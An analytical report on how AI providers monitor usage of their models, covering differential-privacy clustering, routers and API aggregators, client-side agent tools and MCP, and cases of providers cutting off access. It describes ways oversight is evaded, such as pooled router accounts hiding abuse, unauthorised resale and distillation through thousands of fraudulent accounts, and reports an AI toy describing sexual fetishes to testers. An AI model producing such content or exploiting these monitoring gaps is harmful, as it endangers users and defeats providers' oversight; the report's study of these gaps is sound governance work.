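### A formal guarantee and what it costs

Clio's privacy depends partly on models following instructions, which a future model might do less reliably. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe an alternative from Google with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For a method M and any set E of possible results,

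Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ loosens the guarantee slightly. If both were zero, the results could not depend on any single conversation.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it places the cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster, and counts keywords. For each conversation sampled from a cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. A model then writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without receiving the conversations, so it cannot copy a name out of one.

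Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of about a million chats. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found:

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
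| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the first step, from "very low" to "low", removed 11% of the clusters but more than a third of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Common topics probably survived best, because the same amount of noise distorts a large count less.

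Even the setting called "high" gives a fairly loose guarantee. Counting cluster sizes and choosing the keyword list each add 1 to ε, bringing the total to 5. Since e^5 is about 148, one conversation could make a particular result up to about 148 times as likely.

The noise did not make the remaining descriptions worse. A model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keywords kept Urania's short and focused. But when the judge scored the two sets separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

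The guarantee also protects each conversation individually, not everything a person or company sends. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests could still noticeably affect the results. Hiding the hospital's entire contribution would take much more noise, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

### What the totals leave out

These studies may miss some of the most sensitive traffic. The June edition of the Economic Index defines its API data as traffic routed directly through Anthropic, which leaves out customers who use Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Clio's analyses also exclude some organisations with zero data retention. Usage studies published by routers cover only the routers' own customers. If banks and hospitals are more likely than marketing agencies to choose Bedrock or zero retention, the Index undercounts the uses where a failure would do the most harm.

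Even when a provider can see API traffic, a call often contains too little context to show what the work is for. Someone using the Claude app usually explains what they want, but an API call may be one small step in a longer job. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, its coding agent, splits work into small calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks.

The insurer's claims tool might do the same. One call could extract prices from a repair estimate, another could compare them with a price list, and a third could write the recommendation. Clio might file these under data extraction, arithmetic and business writing, with no sign of insurance in the first two. The totals would also depend on how the vendor wrote its software, since a tool that makes 12 calls per claim would appear to get four times as much use as one that makes three.

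The categories describe tasks but not the decisions that follow. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task and little or no further input, which is often true of API calls. But, as with the rules on human review, the calls don't show whether an adjuster read the recommendations.

The June edition has a similar gap for writing. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. People evidently supervised the writing less in Claude Code, but they may still have edited the text before publishing it. Studies of agents' autonomy look more closely at supervision during a task, but they too depend mostly on data that reaches the provider.

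A provider could ask the model to estimate how much harm a failure would cause, but the answers might be worthless. According to Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, Claude will judge every conversation if the question demands it, even when it has no evidence. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a question about users' attitudes to running, where Claude concludes that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Claude would presumably be just as ready to rate how critical a call was if the call contained only a list of 40 prices.

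### One control room among 10 million calls

Suppose a provider handles 10 million API calls a day, and 300 of them come from a tool in the control room of a regional electricity grid. About every five minutes, the tool sends the latest alarms to the model, which ranks them for the operators. If the provider analyses a random sample of 1 million calls, it can expect 30 from the control room:

1,000,000 × (300 ÷ 10,000,000) = 30.

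The actual number would nearly always be between 15 and 45. A rule that removes clusters of fewer than 50 conversations would therefore hide these calls if they formed their own cluster.

Analysing all 10 million calls would raise the number to 300 and would be affordable. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about $4,900 for the day. But all 300 calls come from one account, so a rule that requires several accounts would still hide them.

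The calls might not form their own cluster. If clusters average 150 conversations, as in the simplified Clio that Liu and colleagues built, the 30 control-room calls could be grouped with 120 calls from companies ranking alerts about their computer servers. The labelling model would read 50 summaries, about 10 of them from the control room, and might call the cluster "Prioritise technical alerts". That title would be accurate and pass every privacy check, but nobody reading it would guess that an electricity grid was involved.

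By contrast, a task that makes up 0.5% of traffic would appear about 5,000 times in the same sample, and sampling error would rarely move the estimate outside 0.48% to 0.52%. Methods like Clio therefore measure common uses well but single critical uses badly. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case of misuse.

### Sampling accounts instead of calls

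To find the control room, a provider could sample the same number of calls from every account, however busy it is. Anthropic did something similar for a survey in the June edition of the Index, sampling up to 20 sessions per person to link the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude.

A model given 20 of the control room's calls together would be much more likely to identify the tool's purpose. The provider would have to ask whether other people appeared to rely on the service, allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and keep results that came from only one account.

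Anthropic already relaxes its privacy rules in this way to look for abuse. When it runs Clio for safety purposes, it applies no minimum cluster size and does not remove descriptions that contain private information. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These runs include some direct API traffic, and they have helped Anthropic find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. But the scale that Tamkin and colleagues used to rate conversations runs from friendly chat to explicit threats, so a conversation about ranking alarms for a power grid would probably get the lowest score. To find such uses, the provider would need to add a question about critical use, as well as have access to account-level results.

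Customers would lose a good deal of privacy, because the provider would hold a list of which organisations use its model for which sensitive jobs. An attacker who stole the list would know which grid operators to target and which model to try to disrupt. Anthropic already counts linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm in the data it publishes. Differential privacy could not protect the list, because adding one account has to change the list.

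The provider could publish only the number of accounts in each sector that appeared to run critical services. One account would change such a count by at most one, so adding a little noise would hide whether that account was included. With ε set to 1, a true count of 40 grid operators would usually be published as a number between 38 and 42. A regulator could learn how common these uses were without identifying the operators.

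The provider would still have to label individual accounts, at least temporarily, to produce those counts. The counts would leave out customers on Bedrock, as well as customers with zero data retention who didn't agree to take part. The provider would also have to ask the operators whether they could rank the alarms themselves if the model went down.

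## Routers and API aggregators, 2023–2026

Sampling accounts to find critical users works only if each account belongs to one customer. With a router, also called an API aggregator, thousands of integrators can reach a provider through the same account.

The API aggregator OpenRouter offers more than 300 models from over 60 companies and serves millions of developers and end users, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025).

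### How a router handles a request

Suppose the vendor of the claims tool buys credits from OpenRouter and sends it each claim with the name of a Claude model. OpenRouter picks a host, a company that runs the model, and forwards the request. Claude's hosts include Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. An open-weight model may have many hosts unaffiliated with its developer.

According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, the service by default prefers hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It picks at random among the cheapest of these, weighting each by 1 ÷ price². If one host charges $1 per million tokens and another charges $3, the weights are 1 and 1/9, so the first host gets 90% of the requests. If the chosen host fails, OpenRouter tries the others. Customers can restrict it to certain hosts or list substitute models.

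A model provider may therefore receive only part of an application's traffic. If OpenRouter sends one claim to Anthropic and the next to Bedrock, Anthropic may never receive the second.

By default, OpenRouter sends requests through its own account with the provider. OpenRouter's *Bring Your Own API Keys* (2024) announced that all customers could instead use their own provider accounts by supplying an API key. The provider then knows whose account it is serving, as it would if the customer had called it directly.

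But a customer's requests can take both routes. According to OpenRouter's *Bring your own API Keys*, if a customer's key fails or reaches its rate limit, OpenRouter uses its own account instead, unless the customer has turned this off. After a big storm, the claims tool might reach its key's rate limit by mid-morning and send the remaining claims through OpenRouter's account. Anthropic's records would show the vendor's traffic levelling off, even though the insurer was still using the tool heavily.

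| What Anthropic knows when it hosts the model | Through OpenRouter's account | Through the vendor's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | OpenRouter, and perhaps a code for the vendor | The vendor |
| Content | Receives it | Receives it |
| Purpose | Can infer it from content, but has to ask OpenRouter who the vendor is | Can infer it, and can ask the vendor |
| Volume | The total for all OpenRouter's customers, or for each code | The vendor's traffic, minus any overflow |

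OpenRouter may not know much about a small customer either. Its *Terms of Service*, last updated in August 2026, mention an email address or other contact details for registration. Customers can start with $5 of credits and pay in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter tries to tell model providers which country a request came from, but warns that it cannot always do so accurately.

### Codes, labels and logs

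A router can pass on the codes that integrators create for their end users. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed identity that incorporates the integrator's code, and never forwards the original code. If the integrator sends no code, all its requests share one identity, so the provider can tell one OpenRouter customer from another without learning either's name. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar option for Vercel's router, which forwards codes to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which serves the request. Sending codes is optional with both routers.

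OpenRouter's *App attribution* explains that developers can also send their application's web address, a name and one or more categories, which OpenRouter uses for public rankings. A name like "Claims Assistant" would reveal a good deal about the application's purpose. But the labels are optional, and developers of internal tools gain little from a public ranking. The accepted categories include coding agents, legal tools and role-play, but not insurance, medicine or infrastructure. The documentation does not say whether OpenRouter passes these labels to model providers.

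OpenRouter does not store prompts or responses by default, apart from suspected child sexual abuse material. It gives customers a 1% discount if they let it use their content. For every request, it keeps metadata such as the number of tokens and the response time. It also sorts a small sample of prompts by topic. It says this sample includes prompts from customers who have not opted in, but that it stores their results anonymously.

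Customers can have OpenRouter choose hosts based on the hosts' privacy terms. OpenRouter records whether each host keeps data or trains on it, and assumes the host does both if it cannot establish the policy. If a customer requires zero data retention (ZDR), OpenRouter sends its requests only to hosts that qualify. On October 18, 2026, Google began requiring customers who use its models through Vertex to let it keep, for up to 90 days, any prompts its classifiers flag. By default, OpenRouter now skips the affected hosts for enterprise customers that enforce ZDR but uses them for smaller accounts.

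When a host starts keeping content, the router therefore routes customers with the strictest privacy settings away from that host. As on Bedrock, these customers may include those doing the most sensitive work.

### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

A router can compare use across providers, which no single provider can do from its own traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed metadata for billions of requests totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025.

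The researchers had no access to the text, so they relied on labels from OpenRouter to find out what people used models for. OpenRouter produced these labels by running a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. According to the study, OpenRouter sampled only customers who had opted in, but this conflicts with the company's privacy documentation.

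Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Anthropic received over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens, and more than half of their use was role-play. Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. The average prompt grew fourfold, to over 6,000 tokens, mostly because of programming.

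Programming accounts for a larger share of tokens than of requests. A coding prompt of 20,000 tokens, which is common, counts as much as 40 insurance claims of 500 tokens each. Finance and health had low token volumes in the study, but token volume is a poor measure of how many decisions depended on the models' output in those fields.

The study comes closer to measuring dependence when it follows customers over time. About 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still active with the same model in the fifth month, a far higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had built their systems around the first model that solved their problem. Some DeepSeek users left and later came back. DeepSeek could have noticed that they had stopped using its service, but only the router could see which models they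 tried in between.

OpenRouter could judge an application's dependence on a model better from outages than from volume. If a host fails and the application's requests move to another model within seconds, it has some kind of substitute, but if the requests fail, it may not have one. An application with no substitute could still be unimportant, such as a student's hobby project. The study reports no analysis of requests during outages.

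Outside researchers can use a router's data too. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) drew on a 90-day export of OpenRouter's usage logs covering six model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. But Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRouter's data leaves out much enterprise use.

### Ten thousand applications in one account

Suppose 10,000 applications reach a provider through one router account, and each sets off a false alarm in the provider's classifiers about once every 30 days. The provider would record

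10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 alarms a day,

and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 18. Now one application starts writing phishing emails and sets off 20 more alarms a day. The total rises to about 353, which looks like an ordinary day. If the application had its own account, 20 alarms a day instead of one a month would stand out immediately.

If the provider notices the emails, it could close the router's account, but that would also cut off the 9,999 other applications, possibly including the claims tool. To block only the application behind the emails, it needs the router's help. OpenRouter may suspend a customer at a model provider's request, and it tries to notify the customer. It then leaves the customer to resolve the matter with the provider, which may not know who the customer is.

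The router can solve much of this problem by attaching a different code to each customer's requests. The provider can then see that 20 alarms came from one code and block it. But the same problem can recur one level down. If the claims tool's vendor serves 30 insurers and sends no codes for its end users, one adjuster's misuse could get the tool blocked for all 30, and the provider would not know how many insurers it had cut off.

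### Resale without permission

OpenRouter forbids customers from reselling API access, but some people resell access to models anyway. The provider's records then show the reseller, or whatever name the reseller gave, instead of the people using the model.

A reseller could also charge buyers for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. A buyer who also has official access could check by sending both services the same prompts and comparing the answers, much as Nikolić and colleagues do to trace derivatives. Even an authorised router does not always guarantee an exact version. OpenRouter warns that compressed models may do worse on some prompts, and it lets customers filter hosts by how much they compress open-weight models, though one of the possible values is "unknown". An insurer that approved its tool after testing the full model could therefore be relying on a weaker copy.

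Developers can also use false accounts to copy the abilities of a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms and regional restrictions. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by the time its article appeared. Outsiders do not have the account records needed to check Anthropic's figures or attribution.

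Counting accounts gives the provider a badly wrong idea of who uses its model, both in this case, where Anthropic says three companies looked like 24,000 customers, and in the pooling example, where 10,000 customers look like one.

Anthropic notes that distillation is common and often legitimate. OpenRouter offers a filter that sends requests only to models whose developers allow distillation, but customers have to turn it on.

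### What routers give their customers

With a router, integrators can write their software once and try hundreds of models, and the router finds them a cheap host. On some plans, OpenRouter can keep processing within the EU or the US. Routers also reduce dependence on any one provider. An application with a substitute model could keep working if its usual provider had an outage, retired the model or suspended access.

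But if the claims tool switches from Claude to Gemini at 2 p.m., two policyholders with identical damage might get different recommendations that afternoon. The vendor may have tested only one of the models. The router would have a record of the switch, but neither Anthropic nor Google would know about it.

### Duties that would restore visibility

Routers could pass on more of what they know, or find out more. Some duties would cost much less than others:

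| Duty on the router | What the provider would gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send a stable code for every customer | It could block one application and follow its record over time | Providers could build profiles of customers who wanted to stay anonymous |
| Forward warnings and retirement notices to customers who use the affected model | It could reach customers it cannot identify | Small, since the router's billing records show who uses what |
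| Verify customers and name them when the provider has a good reason to ask | It could question an integrator directly | Slower sign-up, and a risk that the provider uses the names to win customers from the router |
| Ask what each application does and what happens if the model fails | It could learn purpose, and something about dependence | Paperwork for everyone, and answers that go out of date |

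The first two look worthwhile even for small customers, because OpenRouter already produces codes for some providers and can forward a warning without the provider learning anyone's name. If Anthropic found that a model misread repair estimates, for example, OpenRouter could email every customer that had called that model in the past month.

Verifying every customer would be harder to justify, because it would put the same burden on a student spending $5 as on a company running a hospital's software. A router could ask for more information from customers above a certain volume, but this would miss some critical tools that make few calls. OpenRouter already requires customers to supply information it reasonably requests to confirm that they comply with a model's terms. A provider that suspected a customer of breaking those terms could therefore ask OpenRouter to request such information. OpenRouter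 also makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a model suits a high-risk use.

Only one of these duties, asking about purpose and failure, addresses dependence directly, though the vendor could pass on no more than the insurer had told it.

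## Agents whose tools run on the customer's side, 2024–2026

A provider may know which customer is running an agent and receive every request, but still not know what the agent did, because the customer's own software carries out most of the actions. A router, by contrast, can hide who is using the model.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a water company builds an agent to help run a treatment plant. The company's software sends Claude an operator's message, "Tank 2 is overfilling", along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a schema that specifies the tool's inputs. One tool is called "close_valve" and takes a valve number.

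Claude can only request that the valve be closed, by returning a structured call that contains the tool's name, the input "7" and an identifier for the call. The company's software reads the call and may close the valve, ask an operator first, or refuse. It then sends Claude a new request containing the conversation so far and the result as text. Claude either answers the operator or calls another tool, in which case the process repeats.

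Client-side tools are tools that the customer's software executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude never receives the code for these tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models, where developers can choose the format of a tool's result. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of its tool traffic involves tools that customers define. Anthropic also publishes ready-made schemas for running commands, editing files and controlling a desktop or browser, but the customer's software executes those tools too.

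Good engineering can reduce what the provider sees. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in facts that their software already has. A refund tool can take no inputs if the software knows which order the customer is asking about. OpenAI also suggests merging functions that always run in sequence. The water company could use a single tool, "isolate_tank", to close three valves and stop a pump, and the provider would receive one call with no details.

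### The call to close valve 7

Claude's provider could receive the message "Valve 7 closed" from a water company's software in several very different situations. The plant's controller may have closed the valve and checked a sensor. The valve may have jammed half open, if the software reports success whenever it sends a command. Or trainees may be practising on a simulator with no real valve. In any of these cases, an operator may or may not have reviewed and approved the call.

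A system prompt that mentions a training simulator would be a clue, but a developer who wants a realistic test has a reason not to mention it. If the result is false, it misleads both Claude and its provider, and Claude may tell the operator that the tank is safe.

The provider can block a tool call before it reaches the customer, but it cannot take back a call it has already sent. It also may not know whether blocking a call is safer. For example, blocking a call that would close a valve lets the tank keep filling.

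### Tools that the provider runs

Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers, including web search and code execution. Claude may search several times before the customer's software receives an answer. Anthropic knows that each search took place and what it returned, so it does not have to trust the customer to report this. But these tools mostly find and process information. To close a valve or pay a claim, an agent usually needs access to the customer's systems.

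Many agents now reach such systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company can write one MCP server, a program that offers tools, and connect it to any AI application that supports the standard. The application, called the host in MCP, manages the connections and handles users' permissions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host. The valve server would therefore receive the request to close valve 7, but not necessarily the reason for it.

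MCP standardises the messages but does not determine who can see them. If the water company hosts its own agent and keeps the valve server inside the plant's network, Anthropic receives the same call and result as before. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* says that servers set up locally through its desktop app or Claude Code communicate directly from the user's machine.

Customers can instead let Anthropic connect to the server. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the server must then be reachable over the public internet, and Anthropic gets its list of tools and calls them directly. The server's address could reveal that it belongs to a water company. Zero data retention does not cover this feature, so a customer that wants both MCP and immediate deletion has to manage the connection itself.

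| Arrangement | What the provider receives | What the provider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's software runs the tool | The tool's description, the call and any result the customer returns | That the model made the call |
| Provider calls the customer's MCP server | The same, plus the server's address | That the server gave this answer |
| Provider runs the tool | The call and the tool's actual output | That the tool ran and what it returned |

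In the second arrangement, the customer or another company still controls the server and could connect it to a simulator. Providers would also find it hard to confirm that a person had approved a call. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a setting that pauses an MCP call until the customer approves it. OpenAI would know that it had received an approval, but the customer's software could send one without asking anyone.

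### What an agent's record adds

Agents give providers better evidence of what a customer is using the model for than most chats do. Someone who asks a chatbot how to stop a tank overfilling could be a student, but an agent with tools called "read_tank_level", "close_valve" and "page_duty_engineer" is almost certainly used in a plant or a simulation of one.

The record also grows as the agent works, because each request normally repeats the earlier steps. If the insurer's claims tool were an agent, one request might show that it had looked up a policy, compared a repair estimate with a price list, recommended a refusal and sent a letter. Anthropic advises developers to have the model express a decision as a tool call instead of extracting it from prose. If the insurer's developers followed this advice, the provider would receive the refusal as a clearly labelled decision.

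The record might occasionally contain evidence that a customer depends on the agent. For example, a tool result that reads "no operator on site until 06:00" would suggest that a plant relies on the agent overnight.

But the developer may split the work among several sub-agents, each with its own conversation, or start a new conversation for each step. Anthropic then has no reliable way to link the requests into one session, which is also an issue in the later dispute over how long it should keep content. Another obstacle is that a general-purpose tool such as "bash" runs any command the model writes, so its name reveals nothing about the customer's business, although the commands may.

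### What providers have measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from the company's public API. Claude judged each call from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

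Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

These figures describe what Claude could infer from the requests. When Anthropic checked some of the judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. It also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share could be higher.

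Claude also rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. A group of calls that traded cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether any of these trades were real, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Like the Economic Index, the study gives more weight to agents that make many calls and leaves out tasks that few customers share, so the water company's valve tool would not appear in the results.

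Anthropic could see much more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it could link requests into complete sessions. The median turn, the time Claude works before stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

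Anthropic argued against rules that require a person to approve every action, because experienced users seem to supervise by watching and stepping in. The argument is plausible for code, which people can test before using, though Anthropic cautions that other fields may differ. A rule that let people supervise by watching would also be harder to enforce on the API, because watching leaves no trace in the traffic unless the person intervenes, whereas an approval might leave a message.

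A later analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but again only in its own product. OpenAI's study of its own agent, Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), found that weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who assigned at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. According to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026), a model estimated these task lengths, using queries from individuals who had agreed to let OpenAI train on them.

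Providers therefore know most about the agents they sell as finished products, and less about the ones integrators build with their own tools.

### Measuring agents from outside

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published on public MCP servers. Stein used Claude to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions also grew quickly. The research included a trial project with the UK's financial authorities to monitor such tools.

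A regulator can use Stein's method to learn that a type of agent is becoming popular before any provider reports it. But Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and a download does not show whether anyone used the tool. The water company's private valve tool would not be in the data.

People who build agents know what happens after the model responds, so they can provide information that download counts and API traffic don't. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gathered 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, and its case studies include automating insurance claims. According to Stein, the survey found that 68% of agent deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. These findings rely on the builders' own accounts.

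### Identifiers, logs and signed results

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed attaching identifiers to agents' actions. An identifier could mark a request as coming from an AI agent or point to one particular agent. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, permissions, tools and intended sector. The provider would learn the agent's purpose directly from a card that read "water treatment, live plant", if the customer filled it in honestly and shared it.

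*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which ordinary login tokens cannot do. If integrators also sent these identifiers to the provider, the provider could connect requests that now appear unrelated. Banks and other services could encourage adoption by refusing agents without identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) considers identifiers most warranted for agents that could have a large impact, such as those that make financial transactions. But attackers could steal an identifier or use it to target a particular agent.

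So far, MCP does little to identify individual agents. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends but does not require that software identify itself with each request. In an example from the Model Context Protocol project (2026), the software sends the application's name and version, so two agents running the same application could look identical. This information goes to the tool server, and the model provider may never receive it.

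Activity logs could show what happened. The plant's control system could record the valve's position, and the company's software could record who approved the call. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that software for building agents already logged some actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logging. But the customer would hold the most useful logs, and the provider would see them only if the customer shared them.

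A signed tool result could give the provider evidence as the agent works. The valve controller would digitally sign its message with a secret key, and the provider would check the signature with the matching public key. The message would have to include the time and the call's identifier, or the company's software could resend an old one. A valid signature would show that the message came from a device with that key and that nobody had changed it since. It would not show that the valve's sensor worked. A simulator could also sign messages, so somebody would have to keep a register of which keys belonged to real equipment. An operator could sign an approval too, but that would not prove that the operator had read the call.

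*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes logs that would tie each significant action to an agent's permanent identifier, the credentials it presented and a hash of its inputs. These logs would help establish which agent acted and with what authority, but not whether a command, such as one to open a valve, took effect.

| Measure | What the provider could learn | Who has to adopt it | Adoption |
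|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which requests belong together, and the purpose if the card states it | Integrators, providers and the services that agents use | MCP recommends naming the application, not each agent |
| Activity logs | What happened and who approved it, if the customer shares them | Integrators and tool operators | Agent-building software offers some logging, and AIUC-1 requires it |
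| Signed results | Which device sent a result | Equipment makers, integrators and providers | OpenAI accepts unsigned text as a result |

All of these measures reduce customers' privacy somewhat. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over people's activities, records about agents become records about people, and they recommend giving each party the least access it needs. For example, a provider could leave the plant's logs with the water company and ask for those from the relevant hour after an accident. The logs would help the provider find out whether its model was at fault, but the provider would not have known before the accident that the plant was using the model.

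## Cutting off access: the cases of 2025 and 2026

A provider can cut off a customer's access even if it cannot see what happens in the customer's systems, such as whether a water company's valve closed. Since 2025, providers have cut off a rival, a toy maker and users of unofficial coding tools. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer on the evening a government order arrived.

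### Ways to withdraw access

The narrowest measure is to revoke an API key, the secret code that an integrator's software sends with each request. The customer may be able to create a new key unless the provider also bans the account. The provider can instead cut a customer's capacity by accepting less of its traffic, so the customer's product works for fewer people or more slowly. A ban can also cover a whole region, or every company with owners there. The broadest measure is to remove a model for everyone.

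A provider can do all of this itself on its own API. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic has to ask AWS to act. It can presumably act alone on Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) says Anthropic operates. A provider may also need a router's help to block one of the router's customers. When a provider withdraws a model, integrators that offer a menu of models, such as GitHub in its coding assistant Copilot, have to remove it from the menu, or their users will get errors.

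### Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet capacity it sold to the coding tool Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). (Cognition bought Windsurf that July.) Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying the company, not because of misuse. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the main reason and added that Anthropic was short of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said.

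Windsurf still had some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough. It stopped offering the affected models directly to free users, warned of short-term shortages and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users could also enter their own Anthropic API keys, so Anthropic could still serve the same programmers in Windsurf, with the usage billed to their own accounts. By July 16, under Cognition, all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

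On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in "direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products. Nulty did not explain in that statement how Anthropic found out.

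OpenAI did not deny using Claude. The Decoder reported that the company had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes OpenAI's Hannah Wong, who called such testing industry standard and the decision disappointing. Nulty said Anthropic would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic would have trouble checking that OpenAI used this access only for those purposes, because a request to write a sorting function looks the same whether OpenAI wants to measure Claude or improve GPT-5.

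### Companies with Chinese owners

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but some groups kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately and also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic argued that foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

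To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers. It cannot learn this from prompts, because a Singapore company with a Chinese parent may send the same requests as one without. Company registers can help if the customer gives its real name, but a banned company can conceal its identity by using a reseller or proxy accounts.

### The teddy bear

Two months later, researchers at the US consumer group PIRG tested Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked which would be the most fun to explore. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG published its findings. *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025) quotes an OpenAI statement that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer on its API and that "we monitor and enforce them".

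But OpenAI acted only after outsiders had bought the toy and talked to it. OpenAI's monitoring had either missed the conversations or not led to a suspension. This should have been one of the easier breaches to detect, because the offending words were in the model's own answers. However, OpenAI also needed to realise that the user was probably a child.

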